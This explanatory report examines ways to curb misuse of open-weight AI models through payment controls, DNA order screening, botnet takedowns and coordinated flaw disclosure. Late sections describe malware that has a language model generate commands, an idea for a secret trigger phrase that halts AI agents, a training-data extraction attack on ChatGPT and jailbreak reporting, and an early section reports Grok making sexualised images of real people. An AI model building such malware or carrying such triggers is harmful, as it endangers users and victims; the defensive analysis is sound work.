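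In May 2025 Civitai's card processor asked for changes. The site banned some kinds of adult content and tightened its rules on real people's likenesses, but the processor left anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card* reported that users would be unable to buy Buzz or start memberships from 23 May. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) said the processor had left a day early and promised that users would be able to pay by cryptocurrency and bank transfer within a week.

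Civitai then banned all models and images depicting real people. The company said it had to do this to continue its talks with specialist payment firms, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment companies. By then the makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

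A payment firm had achieved in a few weeks what repeated press reports had not. Civitai had much the same reasons to comply as the pill sellers' banks. It had a company name, investors and many customers who paid by card, so it couldn't just reopen under another name. But anyone who had already downloaded a model of a celebrity could keep using it. Others could upload copies elsewhere, including to Hugging Face, which then had to decide whether to remove them. The ban also covered harmless pictures of real people.

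Websites that "undress" people in ordinary photographs are closer to the pill shops. Many run on altered open models, and they sell images or subscriptions to customers who don't want to set up a model themselves. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, and several of the sites went offline. A year later 47 American state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of fake sexual images. An investigator could buy something from such a seller to identify its bank, as the spam researchers did.

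There is some evidence from a comparable trade, "booters", which knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that acting against their payments limited what they could do and made accepting money riskier. Fake-image sites may be harder to pursue, though. The software manufacturer had lawyers, a budget for test purchases and a commercial reason to persist. A teenager whose classmates have made fake pictures of her has none of these, so a public body or a charity would have to make the complaints on victims' behalf.

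Payment can also help by identifying the user. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people at users' request on the social network X. X first limited Grok's image tool there to paying subscribers, arguing that it could then hold abusers to account. Critics objected that X was turning abuse into a paid feature, and within days the company said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could add that block because Grok runs on the company's own computers.

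### Ordering DNA

Money isn't the only thing that a misuser may need from other people. Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a model still has to obtain materials, and may try to order synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's specification and ship by post. Thousands of laboratories buy it for ordinary research. Before making an order, a careful company does two things:

1. It compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
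2. If there is a match, a specialist examines the order and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it.

A DNA company's check works no matter which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. Unlike a payment firm, a DNA company can refuse an order before any harm has happened.

The main gap is that screening is largely voluntary. The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, have agreed to screen, and the consortium says they make up about 80% of the world market. In 2024 the White House's science office told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, which left privately funded buyers free to go elsewhere. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

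AI also makes the comparison harder, because design tools can change a protein's sequence while probably preserving its function. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed many harmful proteins redesigned this way. They shared the problem privately with the software's makers, whose improved tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

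Blocking 97% of orders would ruin a pill seller, who needs thousands of sales, but it is less reassuring for dangerous DNA, because one order that gets through may be enough to cause harm. Customers can also look for a company that doesn't screen, and small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory may eventually let them avoid ordering it. Legally requiring every seller of DNA or of such machines to screen would do more to prevent this than better matching software alone.

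### Home users, cryptocurrency and appeals

Payment controls do nothing about a boy who makes a fake picture of a classmate with a free model on his own computer, because he buys and sells nothing. Card networks can make such images harder for unskilled people to get by removing the sites that offer them at a click, but the effect will shrink as home software gets easier to use.

Sellers can use cryptocurrency to avoid the card networks. Bitcoin didn't keep the software pirates in business, but that was more than a decade ago, and far more people now know how to use it. Cards still seem to matter, though, because Civitai accepted a sweeping ban to get card payments back even after announcing that cryptocurrency would be available within a week. Impulse buyers will often give up if paying is awkward. Victims of extortion don't have that choice, so ransomware gangs can insist on cryptocurrency.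 Card companies therefore have more power over people who sell misuse as a service than over people who use a model to defraud or threaten others.

The most serious objection is about fairness, because a payment firm can shut down a lawful business without a court order or an explanation. In 2024 the processor Stripe dropped WishTender, a gift-list site used by sex workers, because of a "policy change" that WishTender didn't specify. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* found that Stripe had recently added "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses. WishTender found another processor. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'* reports that the games site itch.io, under pressure over adult games in 2025, said it had less ability to push back than Valve, the much larger company behind the Steam games store.

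The complaints against software pirates were fairer than this. The accuser had to own the brand and show evidence from an actual purchase, and each complaint concerned one shop's account. A similar procedure could work for fake sexual images, with a test purchase as evidence, a published rule and a right of appeal. Writing a procedure for "risky AI models" in general would be much harder, and a payment firm that feared fines would probably drop any small model site that somebody complained about.

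## Botnets: takedowns and remote clean-up

When a spammer loses a bank or a hosting company, the hijacked computers stay infected and can still receive commands, which is why spam recovered after the McColo shutdown. Defenders have since learned to take over the channel that carries those commands. In a few cases they have used it to delete the malware (harmful software) from victims' machines. This is the closest anyone has come to recalling something that had already spread on the internet.

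### How a botnet takes orders

An infected computer has to contact its operator, because most home and office networks block connections from outside. The malware therefore contacts a command server at regular intervals, collects any orders and carries them out. Engineers describe this as calling home.

Defenders can disrupt a botnet by cutting infected computers off from the server that controls them. If the malware contains a fixed numeric address, a hosting company can disconnect the server. If it contains a domain name, the operator can move the server, but a registry can suspend the name. Some operators therefore write malware that computes a new list of domain names every day. The operator knows the list in advance and needs to register only one name, while defenders have to block them all. Other botnets have no central server, and the infected computers pass orders to one another.

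Defenders who gain control of a domain name used by a botnet can point it at a sinkhole, a server they run that receives the infected computers' connections. The sinkhole's logs show the infected computers' addresses, so somebody can warn the owners. The sinkhole can also send the computers commands if the malware doesn't check who sent them.

### Conficker's daily list

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that let attackers take over a computer without its user doing anything. Four weeks later someone released Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that exploited the flaw. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

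The worm's first version generated 250 domain names a day under five endings, including .com and .org, and tried them every three hours. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could produce the same lists. But the worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone else from sending it commands, so researchers could cut it off from its author but couldn't make it delete itself.

Cutting off Conficker meant registering every one of its domain names before its author did. In late 2008, the security company FireEye had tried this against Srizbi, a botnet with servers at McColo, but the money ran out after about two weeks and the operators regained control. At first, researchers bought Conficker's names one at a time. Then Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, to help, and Neustar asked ICANN to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request but agreed.

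Registries, security companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group, made up largely of volunteers. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February 2009, the group already held every domain name on the worm's lists for the next ten days. It collected the sinkhole logs at Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies accepted as neutral.

The author replied within weeks with a version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings. Most were country endings, which ICANN's contracts don't cover, so it could only ask their registries for help. It had less than three weeks to do so. A few registries said that their national law forbade the blocking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated. On 1 April the infected computers found no new instructions.

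The longer list was in one way less useful to the author, because each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the group missed one name on the old list, the author could send new orders to every infected computer online that day, whereas one missed name on the new list would reach only about 1% of them. The author would have needed about 100 names to reach 63%. But the new version also let infected computers update one another directly, which no registry could prevent.

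The group's worst mistakes came before April. In March it missed two names through human error (the report elsewhere says three). Despite the group's efforts, the author moved nearly a million computers to the new version. In April the author used the direct links between those computers to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought the fake software for $50 to $100.

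The group's members thought their greatest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the millions of computers that still had the older versions. Nobody knows what the author planned to do with them, so it is hard to say how much harm the group prevented. Its greatest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned up, an effort one member called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million machines still had the older versions.

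According to the report, the volunteers were also exhausted, the US government gave little help and the group had not agreed when to stop. The report recommends two or three paid staff for any future group. Some country registries later stopped blocking names. The group had also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, though it restored them quickly.

### What remained after six years

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole logs to measure how fast Conficker disappeared. The logs cover February 2009 to September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet for most of that time, so any decline came from people cleaning or replacing their computers. The researchers counted IP addresses by the hour because a German home connection typically got a new address every day, so a count over several days would have recorded one infected machine as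 several.

In each of 62 countries, the number of infections rose to a peak, usually around the end of 2010, and then fell by a fairly constant percentage each week. In the median country it fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, infections halve in about a year and a half and fall by 90% in almost five years. Nearly a million computers were still infected at the end of the study.

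Six of the countries (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) had national clean-up programmes. These typically offered help through a website or call centre and passed sinkhole data to internet providers, which warned their customers. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker did not decline significantly faster in these countries than elsewhere. A difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance more than half the time.

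The test covered only six programmes, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's programme also started in 2010, when much of the country's response to Conficker had already happened. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth the cost of calling customers. If so, they were probably wrong, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs, or 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day.

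Software piracy and a country's general level of computer development explained 78% of the variation in peak Conficker infection rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, which also turned off automatic malware removal. In many countries, Conficker even declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The researchers therefore recommend installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies. They cite Finland as a hopeful example, where internet providers have warned infected customers since 2005 and infection rates have stayed low.

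### The domain that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017 through another Windows flaw that Microsoft had already released a fix for. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that the WannaCry worm tried to reach a meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about $10, intending to use it as a sinkhole and count the infections. He learned only afterwards that the worm was written to shut down if the name answered, so registering it had stopped new infections from encrypting files and spreading. The check was probably a clumsy defence against researchers, whose test systems often answer requests for any name, even one that doesn't exist.

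Registering the domain name didn't recover any files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it didn't help computers that couldn't reach the web directly. Versions that used different domain names appeared within days, and researchers registered those names too. The worm's creators had made a mistake that others could easily avoid.

### Emotet, Qakbot and the police

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. An Emotet infection shut down one North Carolina school district's network for two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million. In January 2021 police from several countries took over Emotet's servers, as the U.S. Department of Justice describes in *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

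1. Investigators got into servers outside the United States and found the addresses of about 1.6 million infected computers.
2. On servers in their own countries, police replaced the malware with a file that they had written.
3. The infected computers downloaded the file as part of an update that Emotet's operators had already programmed.
4. The file cut the computers off from the operators. It left alone any other malware that Emotet had installed.

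On 25 April German police used the same route to send a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT (2021), Hong Kong's computer emergency team. The police could do this, unlike the Conficker group, because they held the operators' servers, which sent the malware its commands.

The FBI sought a search warrant for its part in the operation, and the Justice Department stressed that the action didn't touch the owners' own information. Since December 2016, a US judge has been able to issue one warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. However, the uninstaller must also have run on computers in many other countries, whose courts had no say. Few owners are likely to object to losing malware, but a faulty uninstaller could have damaged many computers at once.

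In August 2023 the FBI went further with Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers and helped ransomware gangs get into companies. Krebs on Security reported that the US authorities had court orders to seize the command servers and remove the malware from victims' devices. According to SC Media, the FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The authorities also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

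The botnets Emotet and TrickBot both came back after takedowns. In November 2021, almost ten months after Emotet's takedown, TrickBot began installing Emotet on computers it had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, report that defenders took down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, yet by the following May TrickBot was the most common malware in the company's rankings.

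Qakbot reappeared on 11 December 2023, less than four months after its takedown, but only in a small campaign against the hospitality industry, as SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown* reports. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that its leader largely switched to "spam bomb" attacks, in which his group tricked companies' employees into granting access to their systems, and that he was still doing this in January 2025. These attacks probably take more work per victim than sending orders to hundreds of thousands of computers.

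### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police forces in Europe and North America have carried out repeated rounds of Operation Endgame, a campaign mainly against the malware that gives ransomware gangs initial access to networks. Fortune (2024) reported the first round, and later ones appear in Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025), Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

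| Round | Some of the targets | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Smokeloader and other botnets | Over 100 | Over 2,000 domain names, four arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot | About 300 | 650 domain names, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | One arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 domain names, 14,971 websites cleaned |
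| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 domain names, 681 websites cleaned |

In June 2026 Dutch police also cleaned up hacked websites, such as those of restaurants and garages, that spread the SocGholish malware by showing visitors a fake browser update. They removed the malware and the attackers' hidden access, notified the owners and urged them to change their passwords, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. In the same round a court authorised Microsoft to act against the Amadey and StealC malware, and the company disrupted more than 200 command servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

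Police have targeted several malware operations more than once. They struck at Qakbot again in 2025, and in November 2026 they dismantled another 102 servers tied to StealC, five months after the June round. Officials running Operation Endgame said the 2025 round had targeted successor groups that re-emerged after the first. Server counts measure police work rather than any fall in crime.

### Why strike again if the criminals return

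The case for repeating takedowns doesn't need any of them to be final. Suppose a botnet needs *r* months to recover and police strike every *T* months. If *T* is longer than *r*, the botnet operates for a share of 1 − *r*/*T* of the time. The recovery times of Emotet and Qakbot show what this means:

| Recovery time | Struck every 12 months | Struck every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months (like Emotet) | Active 17% of the time | Never recovers |
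| 3.5 months (like Qakbot) | Active 71% of the time | Active 42% of the time |

The figures are rough, and they overstate the botnets' activity because both returned at a fraction of their former size. They also don't account for what operators learn from each takedown, which works against the police. For example, Conficker's author moved to direct links between infected computers within weeks of the group's announcement.

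Takedowns also produce evidence. Smokeloader's operator sold access to infected computers and kept a database of his customers, which the police seized in 2024. They used it to trace buyers, and in 2025 they detained five people and questioned others. A criminal who rents such a service now has to consider that the police may be reading the customer list. Police also find stolen passwords on seized servers and share them with services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether their own are included.

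### Models that don't call home

Emotet's clean-up worked because police captured the channel its operators had built to change the software on other people's computers. Open weights have no such channel. The program that runs them may check for updates, but a user who wants to keep a model for fraud can turn that off. A court that let the police delete the model would be authorising a search of a suspect's computer, and the police would have to find the suspect first.

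A developer might try to imitate WannaCry's check by training a model to stop whenever it reads a secret phrase. The phrase would never reach a model on a home computer unless the user typed it, but a website could in principle halt unwanted AI agents by putting the phrase on its pages. Further training could remove this response, though, and anyone who learned the phrase could use it to disable honest people's agents.

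Malware that uses a model may have to call one hosted elsewhere. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent plain-language descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model that it reached through Hugging Face's hosted inference, and ran the commands that came back. These collected information about the computer and gathered documents, which the malware sent to the attackers.

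This arrangement makes the malware harder to recognise, since security software often looks for known commands. But LameHug also depended on a company to run the model, even though the weights were public. That company could cancel the access keys inside the malware, and its records could help to identify infected computers, much as a sinkhole's logs do. The attackers included more than 250 keys in case some were cancelled. They could also have run Qwen on a rented server, but police could seize that server like any other command server.

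Malware that carries its own model would avoid both risks. Researchers at New York University built a prototype of ransomware along these lines, which a security company found in August 2025 and at first mistook for a real criminal tool. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through software that can run on the user's own machine. The weights take up about 13 gigabytes, thousands of times as much as ordinary malware, so the download and memory use could reveal the malware. Detection will get harder as small models improve and more people keep one on their computers, since malware could use the copy already there.

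Malware with its own model could decide what to do next without contacting a server, so a sinkhole would have no orders to intercept. But a thief would still have to send the stolen documents somewhere, and a ransomware gang would still have to collect its money. Malware that only destroys files doesn't need to do either, so once it was running, defenders would have no outside connection to cut.

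Police could also shut down criminal services that sell access to a misused open model, but the disruption would be shorter than with a botnet because the seller has no stock of infected computers to rebuild. If the seller can set up again in a week, a shutdown every six months would leave the service running 96% of the time. The seized customer list might then be more useful than the interruption.

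## Reporting flaws: from software to models

Conficker and WannaCry spread through Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Since 1988, the people who find such flaws and the companies that can repair them have developed a routine called coordinated disclosure to get fixes to users before attackers strike. The last step, in which users install the fix, is the hardest to copy for open models.

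### From the Morris worm to CERT/CC

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread between computers running Berkeley Unix, an operating system common at universities. Within 24 hours it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within a day or two. But many sites had disconnected their computers for safety, so emails describing the fixes couldn't reach them.

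William Scherlis, who had helped to fight the worm, then wrote to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded the early internet. He proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that a DARPA official and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed on 14 November to set up the team in Pittsburgh. It became the Computer Emergency Response Team.

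In announcing the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise to deal with every threat. The team's job was to connect experts with affected users and to act as a focal point for finding and repairing flaws. Its coordination centre, now called CERT/CC, still does this, but it can't order a company to fix anything.

### A disclosure, step by step

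The routine varies, but a case that goes through CERT/CC runs roughly as follows, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

1. A researcher finds a flaw and privately tells the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help.
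2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendors, which starts a 45-day clock. It may also warn trusted experts and operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The vendors confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix (a patch).
5. A vendor or CERT/CC gives the flaw a CVE identifier.
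6. The vendors release the patch, and CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw. If a vendor disputes the description, CERT/CC publishes its objections too.
7. Users install the patch.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of flaws, started in 1999. An identifier such as CVE-2008-1447 gives a vendor, a virus scanner and a hospital's IT department the same name for a flaw. Many large vendors assign identifiers for their own products. CERT/CC assigns them when no affected vendor can, or when several vendors are involved and it isn't clear who should. The US government then adds its own entry to the National Vulnerability Database.

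### Deadlines

At first, CERT/CC had no deadline for publishing the flaws reported to it. During the 1990s some vendors took so long to release patches that frustrated researchers began to publish flaws on open mailing lists, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. CERT/CC (2000) responded with a compromise under which, from 9 October that year, it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed.

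Some critics thought CERT/CC's 45-day limit was too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC replies that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. It also defends having a limit because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

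Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows more time but is stricter about exceptions:

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension | Negotiable, for example if a shared standard has to change | Up to 14 days, if the vendor commits to a patch in that time |
| Attackers already using the flaw | May publish sooner | 7 days |
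| After a patch in good time | Publishes on an agreed date | Publishes details 30 days later |
| Who hears early | Vendors, trusted experts, some infrastructure operators | Normally only the vendor |

The 30 days give users time to install the patch. The period can't be much longer, because attackers study patches to work out what was wrong.

Google had reported flaws for more than a decade without giving vendors a deadline to fix them. Many patches took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page updated in July 2025. In February 2015, the team added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it had closed since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. These are Google's figures about its own policy, and the team admits that some vendors may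 have put its reports ahead of other people's.

Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much, because the report usually describes one weakness and a working attack needs several. Anyone able to supply the rest could probably have found another way in.

Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream gap", the period when a company that makes a component has released a fix but the companies that build products with it haven't yet added it. Since July 2025 Project Zero has tried to shorten the gap by announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline date within about a week of each report, without technical details. Manufacturers that use the component then know to expect a patch.

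### One flaw in everyone's software

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the design of the domain name system, so nearly every maker's resolver software had it. A resolver that asks for an address accepts the first reply with the right identification number, one of 65,536, so an attacker could send forged replies and hope to guess the number. Engineers had thought this impractical because after a failed attempt the resolver stored the true answer and didn't ask again for hours.

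Kaminsky noticed that an attacker could make the resolver look up names that don't exist, such as 1.bank.example and then 2.bank.example, and get new guesses each time. A forged reply could also change which name servers the resolver used for all of bank.example, so one correct guess would send every customer using that resolver to the attacker.

The first vendor to release a patch would have shown attackers where to look in everyone else's software. So in March, engineers from the main vendors met at Microsoft and agreed to release their patches on the same day, which they did on 8 July with CERT/CC's help. Patched software sends each question from a randomly chosen port. The reply must match the port number too, so an attacker has to guess both numbers at once. The patch made the attack thousands of times harder without revealing Kaminsky's trick.

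Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw on 6 August. On 21 July, after another researcher had guessed most of it, a security company accidentally published the details, and attack code followed within days. Network operators had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out. The competitors had kept the secret for months because each had customers to protect and there were few enough of them to meet in one room.

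### Whether publication and bug hunting help

The best evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. It estimated that disclosure multiplies a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the median wait would be about 69 days. At 2.5%, it would be about 27 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't published.

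The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering, plotted data from the same researchers and questioned the common belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. But the plot doesn't adjust for other differences between publicly and privately reported flaws, such as severity, so the estimate from Arora and colleagues seems the better guide. Their earlier work also found that publicity has a drawback, because attacks increase when a researcher publishes a flaw before a patch exists.

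Faster patches are only useful if it was worth finding the flaws in the first place. In 2004 the engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it was. A patch tells attackers about a flaw, and many users take months to install it. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps no attacker would ever have found it. Rescorla compared the two choices using *p*, the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

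*p* × (damage from secret attacks + damage after publication) > damage after publication.

Suppose that attacks after publication would cost $10 million and that secret attacks before it would cost another $2 million. A researcher who reports the flaw makes the $10 million loss certain. Keeping quiet leads to a $12 million loss only if an attacker finds the flaw, so reporting is better only if the chance of that is above 83%. Rescorla thought the chance was usually low. He couldn't show that the rate of discovery of flaws in several operating systems fell over time, which suggested that there were too many flaws for two people to find the same one often.

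In 2005, Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with data from Microsoft, which credited outside people with reporting 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004. For 14 of them (7.7%), two or three people had found the same flaw independently before the patch came out. Ozment suggests several reasons, including that researchers use similar tools and rush to look for newly discovered types of mistake.

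The 7.7% rate is far below 83%, so it doesn't overturn Rescorla's conclusion on its own. But it covers only the months in which Microsoft was preparing a patch, and people use software for years. Ozment thinks the rate is too low even for those months. Rescorla's formula also treats the damage after publication as fixed, although vendors and users can reduce it by patching faster. He left out the possibility that publicity makes vendors write better software, because he knew of no good evidence for it.

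Later work found that the number of remaining flaws does fall, though slowly. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Reports of flaws in the oldest code declined over seven and a half years, but half of those flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD records to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They found that both had become more secure, although newer code wasn't necessarily better than old code. Rescorla was right to ask for evidence, but most of the evidence since then favours finding and fixing flaws.

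### More reports and new duties in 2026

AI has probably weakened Rescorla's argument further. If a researcher finds a flaw by asking a widely available model to examine a program, an attacker can ask the same model. In the example above, a 90% chance of rediscovery would make reporting the better choice.

The number of recorded flaws surged in 2026 as models became better at finding them. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list is small but shows a similar rise. By 3 November it had 107 reports for 2026, 56 of them from the previous ten weeks. Vendors had dealt with 57, half of them within 42 days. Six were overdue, including five in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Only 11 of the 57 have a listed date for when protection first reached a user's device.

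The main shortage is therefore now of people to check and fix flaws, especially in free software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in important software, has reported flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. A 90-day deadline may be unreasonable for a volunteer with 300 reports, even if it suited a vendor with three reports.

Governments have also begun to require reports. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices there to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A company must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The EU's AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. De Gregorio (2025)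 notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the AI Act exempts free and open-source models from most of its obligations unless they pose a systemic risk.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

An AI model can fail in ways that lists of software flaws were not designed to record, such as giving a suicidal person harmful advice. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as they might have done with a browser flaw.

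But people who found flaws in AI models had no agreed procedure for reporting them. In March 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It argued that developers can't find every flaw themselves, and that outsiders who test a model risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Under the proposal, researchers would use a standard report form. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws and offer a safe harbour, promising not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could do this with tags. Meta might subscribe to the tag for Llama 3.3, one of its open-weight models, and a government agency to anything tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

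By 2026 there were many places to report a flaw in an AI model, but they worked differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations in some way. The forms ranged from seven questions to 53. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

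FLARE-AI is also the name of the researchers' own form, which they built after consulting 49 experts. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. Otherwise it asks between six and 30 questions and produces a report that software can read. The person can keep the report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. Organisations that worked with the project include CERT/CC, MITRE (which runs the CVE list) and Hugging Face.

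The form should save reporters much repetition. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave flaws that pass from a model to its derivatives for later work, though these matter most for open weights. A tag for Llama 3.3 would alert Meta, but reaching the people who have adapted the model would require a record of who they are, which is often missing.

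### A hosted model and a downloaded one

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 also encouraged self-harm, as Casper and colleagues note. The company began to undo the update three days after release, and users didn't have to do anything. If testers had found the same fault in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

Many people would switch if the flaw hurt them. Suppose an open model tends to write code with a particular security hole. A business that uses it would want a corrected version for the same reason that the owner of a vulnerable computer would. But the upstream gap would be wider than for phones, because the maker of a derivative can't simply add the fix to an existing model and would usually have to repeat the further training on the corrected version. A hobbyist who made a Welsh-speaking model two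 years ago may not do that.

A flaw that helps people do harm is different, because those people won't switch to a fixed version. A typical example is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Reporting a jailbreak in an open model does little good or harm, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can train the refusals away instead.

But the same wording may also work on hosted models, where publishing it can do real damage. Project Zero's argument that a published flaw is only one part of an attack doesn't apply to a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window. Someone who finds one on an open model should therefore tell the developers of hosted models before publishing it.

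### What a report can do without a patch

When nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, a report of a flaw can still help others limit the harm. Companies that sell hosted inference can filter requests that exploit the flaw or stop offering the model, and their customers can't undo that. A model library can put a warning on the model's page. Users can change how they work with the model. If it readily obeys instructions hidden in emails, for example, they can make sure it doesn't have access to their inbox and their bank account at the same time.

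A report can also improve the developer's next model, depending on the flaw. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which developers removed material from the training data to keep the model from learning it. This has substantially reduced what some models know about dangerous biology, and the effect lasts fairly well when others train the model further. It has worked less well for habits such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. The older model remains available after a safer one is released, but it will fall behind over time.

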